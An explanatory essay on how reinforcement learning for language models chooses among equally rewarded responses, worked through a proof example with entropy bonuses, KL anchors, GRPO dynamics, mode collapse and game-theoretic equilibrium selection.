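# How Training Chooses Among Equally Acceptable AI Policies, and Whether the Choice Can Be Defended

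## What does it mean for training to choose among acceptable policies?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often several different behaviours earn the same top reward. Training still ends with one of them, or a mixture, and we can't use the reward to explain which.

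Suppose a language model is asked to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, and it has only four possible responses. Answer A proves the formula by induction. Answer B pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Answer C counts handshakes among n + 1 people. All three are correct and earn a reward of 1. Answer D contains a mistake and earns 0. Before reinforcement learning, the model produces A with probability 0.60, B with 0.30, C with 0.05 and D with 0.05.

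These four numbers are the model's policy for this prompt. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this problem is simpler than most in reinforcement learning because, in the standard set-up, the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so one prompt and one response are a complete episode. Training is meant to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over responses drawn from the policy. Here it starts at 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.95.

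The only way to raise the expected reward is to take probability away from D. Once D has none, the expected reward is at its maximum of 1, however the model divides its probability among A, B and C. A model that always gives the induction proof scores 1, as does one that always counts handshakes and one that gives each proof a third of the time. The acceptable set contains all the policies that tie for the highest score under the stated objective. For this prompt, one can picture the set as a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at the corners and all the mixtures in between.

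*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the general version for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The objective is the total probability a policy puts on correct responses. That total cannot exceed 1, and every policy that gives only correct responses reaches 1, so all such policies are optimal. In practice, a language model never gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so training approaches the set of acceptable policies but never fully reaches it.

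Whether a policy is "acceptable" depends only on the stated objective. A teacher might much prefer the pairing argument to the induction, but that preference doesn't affect which policies are acceptable unless it enters the reward. Since the objective doesn't distinguish among acceptable policies, something else must determine which one the system reaches. A tie-breaker is any feature of training that does this.

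### Where the starting probabilities come from

A language model goes through several stages of training before it reaches this point. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, then trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model generates its own responses, and each update makes the ones that scored well more likely. The score may come from a checker, as in the proof example, or from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human comparisons to predict which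 responses people prefer. Lambert says the early recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 100,000 prompts for the reward model and another 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Recent recipes use far more data and repeat or reorder the stages.

The probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05 thus come from earlier training. Induction might start out more likely simply because textbooks use it more often. The example starts from the base model, although in practice reinforcement learning more often starts from the supervised model.

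### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities come up constantly in discussions of tie-breaking, because developers often add one or both to the reward. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of response y. The starting policy's four terms are 0.306, 0.361, 0.150 and 0.150, for an entropy of about 0.967. A policy that always gives the same answer has entropy 0. Four equally likely answers give the maximum, ln 4, or about 1.386. An entropy bonus adds α times this quantity to the reward, where α is a number that the developer picks.

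The entropy of a real language model depends on what it is computed over. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin et al., 2026) distinguishes token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, from sequence entropy, the spread over complete responses. A model could vary its wording at every step and still give the induction proof each time, so its token entropy would be a poor guide to the variety of its proofs. The calculations here treat each of the four answers as a single response.

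KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ it is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ρ(y)].

Let ρ be the starting policy. A model that always answers A has a divergence from ρ of ln(1/0.60), about 0.511. For a model that splits its answers evenly among A, B and C, the three terms are −0.196, 0.035 and 0.632, which sum to about 0.472. Always answering C gives a much larger divergence, ln(1/0.05) or about 2.996, because C is rare under ρ. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence of ρ from "always A" is infinite, because ρ gives some probability to answers that have zero probability under "always A". A KL anchor subtracts β times KL(π‖ρ) from the reward, where π is the trained model's policy, so a larger β keeps the model closer to ρ.

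| | Starting policy | Always A | Even split of A, B, C | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | 0.967 | 0 | 1.099 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.511 | 0.472 | 2.996 |

All three trained policies have the same expected reward. Entropy is the same for "always A" and "always C" but different for the even split, while KL divergence puts "always A" and "always C" far apart. Adding either quantity to the objective, even with a tiny coefficient, therefore ranks policies that tie on expected reward.

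### Ties that nobody set out to break

Leaving out both terms does not produce a neutral result. Lochab and colleagues studied this case using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The outcome of this comparison, called the response's advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, and how strongly. All correct responses in a group have the same advantage.

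In a group of eight responses, the starting policy in the proof example would yield on average 4.8 copies of A, 2.4 of B and 0.4 of C. Each copy is reinforced equally, so A gets twelve times as much reinforcement as C on average, and C is missing from about two groups in three. The next group then comes from a policy that leans further towards A. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the log of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the gap between those probabilities, so the more probable answer's lead tends to grow faster as it widens.

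They checked the argument in a small simulation with twenty possible outputs, three of them correct, and ran it five times from each of several starting points. When the three correct outputs began with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the one that started most likely came to dominate in all five runs. The same happened with much smaller initial differences, at 1.5:1.2:1. When all three started equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance. The first output dominated in three runs and the other two in one each. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so a developer tracking only accuracy would not have noticed that one correct output was displacing the others.

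In this simulation, the starting probabilities broke the ties between correct answers, and where those were equal, chance in sampling did. Neither is a term in the objective. If every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and GRPO makes no change, so the sorting among correct answers happens while the model is still making some mistakes. The simulation adjusts twenty separate numbers, whereas a language model's responses share parameters, so making one proof more likely may also make a similar proof more likely. The simulation shows the mechanism clearly but gives little idea of how strong the effect is in a large model.

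Lambert reports a different account of the built-in preference, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call RL's Razor. They argue that, among the many high-reward solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find those with a small KL divergence from the original policy. The simulation fits this account only loosely. "Always A" is much closer to the starting policy than "always C", but the even split is closer still, and the simulated runs moved away from it.

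### Ties between players

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Developers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, two warehouse robots can each go to a heavy crate, which takes two robots to lift, or carry small boxes alone. The table gives the first robot's payoff and then the second's.

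| | Second robot: crate | Second robot: boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot: crate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First robot: boxes** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both robots to go to the crate, because a robot that switches to boxes drops from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to carry boxes, because a robot that switches to the crate drops from 3 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each robot goes to the crate with probability 3/4. Either choice then gives the other robot an average of 3, so neither gains by changing. One robot at the crate and one at the boxes is not an equilibrium, because the robot at the crate would do better with boxes.

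For a game, the acceptable set consists of all equilibria of the training game. Carrying boxes therefore counts as acceptable, even though both robots would be better off at the crate, because neither robot can do better by switching alone.

Multiplicity in AI training comes in three kinds, with different stakes. In the first, a single agent can choose among several answers that earn the same reward, like the three proofs, so any difference that matters must lie in something the reward leaves out.

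A two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, may also have many equilibria, but they all have the same value, meaning the same expected payoff for each side. Suppose one player picks Top or Bottom and an opponent picks Left, Middle or Right. Left gives the first player 0 in either case. Middle gives 3 against Top and 1 against Bottom, and Right gives 1 against Top and 3 against Bottom. The opponent wants to keep this payoff as low as possible and so chooses Left, which makes Top, Bottom and every mixture of them equally good. The choice matters only if the opponent errs, because Top does better against Middle and Bottom does better against Right. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can also take their strategies from different equilibria and still end up in equilibrium.

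Coordination games like the robots' have neither property. Some equilibria can leave the players better off than others, and a robot that plays its part in the crate equilibrium while its partner plays the boxes equilibrium gets nothing. A tie-breaker can therefore lower the players' payoff under the objective itself. For instance, it may favour the safer equilibrium over the one with the higher payoff, which is the idea behind risk dominance.

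Game theorists faced this problem long before anyone trained neural networks. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains why Nash's concept was attractive. Suppose a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and everyone knows the theory. If some player could then gain by ignoring the recommendation, the theory would defeat itself, so the recommended strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. But the argument starts from Nash's premise that "a rational prediction should be unique". When a game has several equilibria, they all meet the requirement that nobody should want to deviate, so the requirement doesn't tell a player which strategy to choose.

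In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten proposed rational criteria for choosing a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game, meaning one whose players have no outside means of enforcing agreements. Van Damme reviews this and rival proposals. He finds that the properties one would want from a solution easily conflict, and he expects the search for a universal rule to continue.

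A theorist can leave the question open, but a training run always ends with some policy. Van Damme mentions another interpretation of equilibrium, also discussed by Nash, in which short-sighted players learn by playing a game repeatedly. This is much closer to how AI agents train. The learning process selects the equilibrium, and which one it reaches is a factual question. Whether the players ought to be at that equilibrium is a separate question, but the term "equilibrium selection" covers both.

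### Why the tie-breaker is hidden

Tie-breakers are seldom secret, since papers print the values of α and β and anyone with the training code can read them. But their role in choosing between behaviours goes unnoticed, because developers normally introduce them for other reasons. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that adding entropy to the objective improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on a poor fixed course of action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) recommends it for stability and exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the KL penalty as protection against a policy that exploits errors in the reward model. These are sound engineering reasons, but they don't bear on whether a model should prove a formula by induction or by counting handshakes.

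The usual tests do not reveal the choice either. Lochab and colleagues compared entropy bonuses of different strengths by the share of maths problems a model solved in one attempt and in 64. Such scores are useful for tuning, but a problem counts as solved whichever correct answer the model gives.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), gives two technical purposes for its KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model within the range where the reward model is reliable. For one group of tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a given style, the penalty was also openly part of the task's definition. Ziegler and colleagues asked the human judges to evaluate only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

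## What does an entropy bonus choose?

An entropy bonus pays a policy for spreading its probability, so among policies with equal expected reward it favours the most even spread. For a single decision, the best policy has a simple formula. Training with the bonus maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π),

where r(a) is the reward for action a. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must not change the total. This requires r(a) − α ln π(a) to be the same for every action, which gives

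π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ exp(r(b)/α),

with the sum running over all actions b. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) calls this the softmax optimal policy. Actions with equal rewards have equal probabilities, whatever the value of α. An action whose reward is lower by δ has exp(−δ/α) times the probability.

In the proof example, each correct answer is therefore exp(1/α) times as likely as the mistaken answer D. At α = 0.5, A, B and C each have probability 0.319 and D has 0.043. At α = 0.1, D has about 0.000015. As α approaches zero, the probability of each correct proof approaches one third. The starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05 don't appear in the formula, so a model trained to this optimum would count handshakes as often as it used induction.

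With any positive α, a single policy is best, although it still makes some mistakes. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the lost reward shrinks exponentially in 1/α, so a small bonus can settle the choice among proofs with almost no loss of accuracy. The bonus can also speed up learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that under plain policy gradient the gap to the best reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t steps, while with the bonus the policy approaches the softmax optimum exponentially fast.

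### When one route has more continuations

This changes when the agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose it first turns left or right. After a left turn there is one way to finish, and after a right turn there are three. All four routes earn a reward of 1.

On the right, the agent does best to choose evenly among the three continuations, which adds a bonus of α ln 3. Turning right is therefore worth 1 + α ln 3 and turning left is worth 1. The softmax formula gives the odds of right over left:

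exp[(1 + α ln 3)/α] / exp(1/α) = exp(ln 3) = 3.

α cancels, so the agent turns right three times out of four whether α is 1 or one millionth. Each complete route has probability 1/4.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for environments where actions have predictable effects. The optimal policy gives each complete path a probability proportional to exp(return/α), where the return is the sum of rewards along the path. An outcome that the agent can reach by more paths is therefore more likely. In the paper's example, an agent builds molecules by adding fragments. A molecule that it can assemble in two orders comes up twice as often as an equally good one that it can assemble in only one. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out that outcomes that take more steps to construct typically have exponentially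 more paths, so this kind of training can enormously overweight those outcomes.

The order in which a chemist's program adds fragments doesn't matter, so the extra weight is clearly an error here. Deleu and colleagues correct it by lowering the reward along each path according to how many paths lead to the same result. If the three right-hand routes all ended in the same place, the correction would subtract α ln 3 from the reward for each, and the agent would turn left and right equally often.

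The three-to-one split also depends on the implementation giving the first decision credit for the entropy of the second. A simpler implementation rewards entropy at each step separately and gives earlier steps no credit for it. Both turns at the fork then have the same value, and the policy divides evenly between them. Two developers could therefore both report "an entropy bonus with α = 0.001" and end up with different policies.

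### Tokens, responses and meanings

A language model writes from left to right, so only one path leads to each text. Deleu and colleagues note that the bias then disappears, and equally rewarded texts are equally likely. But people care more about what a text says than about its exact wording, and many texts can express the same idea.

Suppose the induction proof has 900 acceptable wordings, the pairing proof 90 and the handshake proof 10. A bonus on the entropy of whole responses makes all 1,000 texts equally likely in the limit, so the model gives the induction proof 90% of the time. A proof with more possible wordings gets more probability, whatever its merits. Padded proofs also get more probability, because a filler sentence with ten possible wordings multiplies the number of texts by ten.

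Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two kinds of variety. Among valid correct responses,

entropy of responses = entropy of strategies + average entropy of wordings within a strategy.

A bonus on the left-hand side rewards a new idea and a new phrasing equally. If the bonus applied only to the entropy of strategies, each of the three proofs would get a probability of one third.

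The effect of the third possibility, a bonus on each next token, depends on where the texts branch. Suppose one opening word leads only to induction, while another leads to a later choice between pairing and handshakes. If the program gives no credit for later entropy, the model splits its probability evenly at each branching point.

| Bonus on | Induction | Pairing | Handshakes |
|---|---|---|---|
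| Whole responses | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Strategies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Next tokens, without credit for later entropy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A bonus on strategies requires somebody to decide which proofs count as the same strategy. Listing two versions of the pairing proof separately would raise their combined share from a third to a half. The principle of indifference in probability theory has the same problem. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, avoid sharp categories by penalising a policy for concentrating on similar correct responses, but the developer still has to supply a measure of similarity.

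### Why language-model developers rarely use it

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, observes that the usual algorithms for language models, including GRPO, have no entropy bonus, although the bonus is common in robotics and games. Shen's explanation is that nearly all possible texts are worthless. The bound on the reward lost to the bonus contains the term

α ln(number of possible responses / number of best responses).

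In the proof example this is only α ln(4/3). For responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, the logarithm of the number of possible responses alone is about 11,900. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when fewer were. *TRE* (2026) similarly reports that a coefficient of 0.0001 helped at a length of 32 tokens but not at 512.

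Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus for average token entropy. With a coefficient of 0.005, the model was producing gibberish by step 40, giving nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. A coefficient of 0.001 avoided this, but in their comparison the plain bonus raised average accuracy only from 44.2% to 44.5%.

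The gibberish probably arose from the training process, not because the objective favoured it. Even a uniform choice among 150,000 tokens would add a bonus of only about 0.06, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. But during training, one odd token makes the next harder to predict, and once every response in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward and only the bonus still changes the policy. The formula for the optimum is therefore a poor guide to what a run with a badly chosen coefficient will produce.

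Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus to the most likely tokens, the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold. They also target the model's initial entropy instead of the maximum. This raised average accuracy to 46.1%, but it changes what the bonus selects. If each proof were a single token and the threshold were 0.9, the set would contain only A and B at the start, so the bonus would even out induction and pairing and do nothing for handshakes. The original formula didn't include the earlier model's preferences, but here they affect the bonus by determining which tokens count.

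### Training without a bonus

If there is no bonus, the result depends on the starting policy and the learning rule. Müller and Cayci analyse the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how far the action probabilities move. Ordinary gradient methods measure it by how far the parameters move. For a single decision, the natural gradient in continuous time gives

π_t(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp(r(a) t),

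where π_0 is the starting policy and t is training time. Two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio throughout. In the proof example, D's share goes to the others in proportion, and the model ends with 0.632 for A, 0.316 for B and 0.053 for C.

This is the information projection of the starting policy onto the acceptable set, meaning the acceptable policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Müller and Cayci prove the same for many-step problems, weighting the divergence in each state by how often the policy visits that state. They also show that the policy at time t is exactly the one that a KL anchor to the starting policy with strength 1/t would select, so training longer has the same effect as weakening the anchor. If training starts from a uniform policy, the closest optimal policy is also the one with the most entropy, weighted by state visits in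 the same way.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, discounted future rewards, exact gradients with no sampling noise, and infinitely small steps. The starting policy must give every action some probability, and every state must be reachable. The theorem covers a policy with a separately adjustable probability for each action in each state, which is very different from a neural network.

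Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, study a method that learns from sampled experience. A critic estimates how good each action is, and an actor adjusts the policy accordingly. The method uses no entropy bonus or deliberate exploration, and its samples come from one unbroken sequence of experience. They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training stays within a fixed KL divergence of the optimal policy with the highest entropy. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards and transitions that are linear in the state's features, and an optimal policy that can get from any state to any other. The algorithm also starts from a uniform policy, so a bias towards high entropy is hard to distinguish from a bias towards the starting policy.

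"Biased towards" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. The bound on the divergence is ln k + 1/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 101. A policy could satisfy it while giving one of three equally good actions a probability of around e⁻³⁰⁶. The theorem rules out giving a good action zero probability but does not guarantee anything close to an even split. Hu and colleagues also define the highest-entropy policy as uniform over the best actions in each state. At the fork, that policy turns right half the time, rather than the three-quarters of the time that a bonus with full credit would give.

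### How maximising reward can narrow the choice

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that maximising expected reward makes a policy concentrate on a few outcomes even when others are equally good.

Their analysis uses the ordinary gradient. A network usually produces a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Mei and colleagues give the resulting update: an action's score changes in proportion to its advantage (its reward minus the current average) multiplied by its own probability. That extra factor of probability is the source of the trouble. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, Sinha and colleagues derive

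d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Under the natural gradient, the right-hand side would be a_i − a_j, which is zero when the rewards are equal. The ordinary gradient instead makes the more probable of two equally good answers even more probable relative to the other. Lochab and colleagues found the same feedback in GRPO, but here it occurs without sampling noise.

Solving these equations for the proof example shows how far the narrowing goes by the time the model reaches a given error rate.

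| Error rate | Induction | Pairing | Handshakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (start) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 1% | 0.724 | 0.236 | 0.030 |
| 0.1% | 0.867 | 0.120 | 0.012 |
| 0.01% | 0.949 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

In the limit, the probability of induction approaches 1. But the process slows down, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining error rate. Sinha and colleagues describe the ratio between outcomes as growing exponentially, which would require the advantages to stay constant. For equally good answers the advantages shrink, so the collapse is much more gradual.

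An entropy bonus changes the objective, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that it adds a force pulling the ratio between the probabilities of any two equally good answers back towards one. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse happens regardless of entropy bonuses is therefore true only when the objective is expected reward alone. But the force may not be strong enough in practice to prevent collapse. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one with 35 paths leading to it and the other with 7. At the exact optimum for an entropy bonus with full credit, one-sixth of the runs that reached either destination would end at the second. Their GRPO agent, trained with an entropy bonus, went to the first almost every time, a stronger preference than the five-to-one ratio of paths can explain.

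### Dividing the reward by the probability

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor that favours common answers. The policy then has a resting point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which again gives each correct proof a probability of one third.

In practice, the method estimates probabilities from each group of samples. Suppose a group of eight correct responses contains five copies of A, two of B and one of C. Ordinary GRPO would change nothing, since all are correct. With scaling, each copy of A gets a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6, each B gets 4 and C gets 8. The average is 3, so training makes A less likely and B and C more likely. An answer missing from the group still gets no reward. If the program treated every distinct text as a separate outcome, eight differently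 worded responses would all get 8 and nothing would change. So, like a bonus on strategies, the method requires someone to decide which responses count as the same.

Scaling also affects the choice between answers that earn different rewards. If one answer earned 1 and another 0.5, the policy would give the worse answer a third of the time. A policy trained with an entropy bonus and a very small α would almost never give it.

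The experiments show large gains in variety. On HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit the same evidence, Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid hypotheses that a trained language model produced across repeated samples.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

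These are averages over five runs. In a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, scaling raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 5,695 with the established REINVENT method to 7,371. At a stricter threshold, it raised the number from 418 to 1,580. But the results are sensitive to the settings. On the causal task, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the minimum probability that the program allowed in the division. The HypoSpace tasks also have a finite list of valid answers, so outcomes are much easier to count than they would be for essays or open-ended advice.

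### What reconciles the results

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems assume different learning rules. Natural-gradient updates preserve the ratios between the probabilities of equally good answers, while ordinary softmax updates widen them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find similar differences among training algorithms for language models. In their analysis, STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, converges on a single answer. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, tends to equalise the probabilities of the preferred ones. Because they model GRPO with a natural-gradient flow, they find that it preserves ratios on average, but random sampling makes the policy drift until a few answers dominate. Which answers dominate is therefore a matter of chance in their account, whereas Lochab and colleagues, who use ordinary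 softmax scores, find that it depends mostly on the starting probabilities.

Measurements on reasoning models show that entropy falls during training, though less of the loss is in strategies than the overall figures suggest. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of GRPO-style training consistently find a rapid decline. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the decline mainly to tokens in responses that scored above average. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other possible causes, including the reuse of old samples and premature confidence at a few important decision points.

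Most of these studies track token entropy, but Yu and colleagues also counted strategies. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using six algorithms, and had a model judge sort the valid correct solutions by approach. They then computed an effective number of strategies, the exponential of the strategy entropy, which is 3 for an even split among three approaches and 1 if the model always uses the same one. Every algorithm for which they could report a result reduced this number, but none brought it close to 1. After training, the smaller model kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of its original effective number, and the larger model kept between 85.9% and 96.2%.

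GTPO drove token entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training but still kept 83.7% and 85.9% of its strategies at the two model sizes. A model can therefore be nearly certain of each next word within a solution and still use several approaches across solutions. Some of the lost entropy came from mistakes, since failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones. The narrowing may still have done some harm. GTPO kept the fewest strategies at both sizes, and the share of problems that the smaller model could solve in 64 attempts fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm only once, for a single pass through 8,000 problems, and the models were still getting many problems wrong at the end. In the proof example, the effective number of proofs would fall to 88% of its starting value when the error rate reached 1%, and to 55% when it reached 0.01%.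 Longer training on problems that a model already solves reliably could therefore narrow its strategies much further.

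## What does an anchor to the base model choose?

A KL anchor works like an entropy bonus combined with a penalty for responses that the reference policy makes unlikely. This follows from an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025):

−KL(π‖ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln ρ(y).

Subtracting β KL(π‖ρ) from the reward therefore has the same effect as adding an entropy bonus of strength β and changing the reward for each response y from r(y) to r(y) + β ln ρ(y). Since ln ρ(y) is negative, the change is a deduction, and it is larger for rarer responses. Putting the new reward into the softmax formula gives the best policy:

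π(y) ∝ exp[(r(y) + β ln ρ(y)) / β] = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on that response's reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the results by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

In the proof example, the factor is exp(1/β) for each correct answer and 1 for the mistaken answer D. At β = 0.5, A has probability 0.627, B 0.314, C 0.052 and D 0.007. At β = 0.1, A has probability 0.632, B 0.316, C 0.053 and D about 0.000002. The odds among A, B and C stay at their starting values of 12 to 6 to 1 at every β because the common factor cancels.

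GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out this property in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A developer who wants more handshake proofs might weaken the anchor to give the model more freedom. At the optimum, this makes mistakes rarer but does not change the ratio of handshake proofs to induction proofs.

As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the acceptable policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy (the starting policy's information projection onto the acceptable set). That divergence is 0.051, compared with 0.472 for the even split and 0.511 for "always A".

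The anchor also avoids the entropy bonus's problem of favoring proofs that can be worded in more ways. Suppose the induction proof's 900 wordings have a combined probability of 0.60 under the reference policy. If all of them earn a reward of 1, training multiplies each wording's probability by the same factor, so induction keeps its share however many wordings it has, and nobody has to decide which proofs count as the same.

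### How much reward a rare answer needs

When the rewards differ, GX-Chen and colleagues give the odds between two responses as

ln[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = ln[ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

For the handshake proof (C) to become as likely as the induction proof (A), its reward must be higher by β ln 12, or about 2.485β, to offset the reference policy's 12-to-1 odds in favor of A. That difference is about 0.25 at β = 0.1, but only about 0.0025 at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting.

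They tested this exchange rate in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two groups of good ones. One group had a reward of 0.75 and was fairly likely under the reference policy, with a log-probability of about −4.05. The other had a reward of 1.0 but was less likely, at about −5.95. By the formula, the policy should switch groups at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the policy favoured the likelier group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

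Exact ties and near-ties therefore behave very differently under a weak anchor. With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the best policy keeps the base model's odds among correct answers, however small β is. But suppose a reward model scores the handshake proof 0.01 higher than the induction proof. At β = 0.001, the best policy then gives the handshake proof about 1,800 times as often as the induction proof. That 0.01 might reflect something people value or an error in the reward model. A small penalty for length could have the same effect.

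### Mixing the anchor with an entropy bonus

If the objective contains both an entropy bonus of strength α and an anchor of strength β, the total weight on entropy is α + β. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the resulting optimum:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/(α+β)) exp[r(y)/(α+β)].

This multiplies the base model's log-odds between equally rewarded answers by β/(α+β). The table shows the split among the three correct proofs, leaving out the small probability of a mistake.

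| Ratio of α to β | Log-odds multiplied by | Induction | Pairing | Handshakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (anchor only) | 1 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.354 | 0.145 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Entropy bonus only | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Only the ratio between the two coefficients matters for tied answers. Setting both to 0.1 gives the same split as setting both to 0.001, although 0.1 allows many more mistakes. The table treats each proof as a single response. If each proof could be worded in many ways, the entropy term would again favour the proof with more wordings.

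Sinha and colleagues instead propose adding a KL anchor to inverse probability scaling. The scaling alone would make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, and β sets where the policy falls between that distribution and the reference policy. Because the scaling already counteracts collapse, the developer can choose β according to how much of the reference policy's behaviour is worth keeping.

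### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

The anchor so far has used the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖ρ). The forward divergence, KL(ρ‖π), puts the reference policy first. A common rule of thumb is that minimising the reverse divergence is "mode-seeking", or concentrates on one peak of a distribution, while minimising the forward divergence is "mass-covering", or spreads over all the peaks. The rule suggests that switching to the forward divergence would preserve variety.

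GX-Chen and colleagues show why the rule can mislead. It describes what happens when one fits a restricted shape, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. The more useful question is which distribution the full objective, including the reward, makes optimal. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = β ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

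where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers have the same denominator, so A, B and C keep their 12 to 6 to 1 odds here too. The main difference in the proof example is in the mistakes. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty leaves D with a probability of about 0.5%, some two thousand times as much as the reverse penalty does.

Under either direction, the optimum can concentrate on a single mode because a weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward, or because the rewards are equal but the base model already strongly prefers one answer. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself induces diversity collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". "Collapse" is too strong a word for exact ties, because the optimum preserves all the variety that the base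 model had among correct answers.

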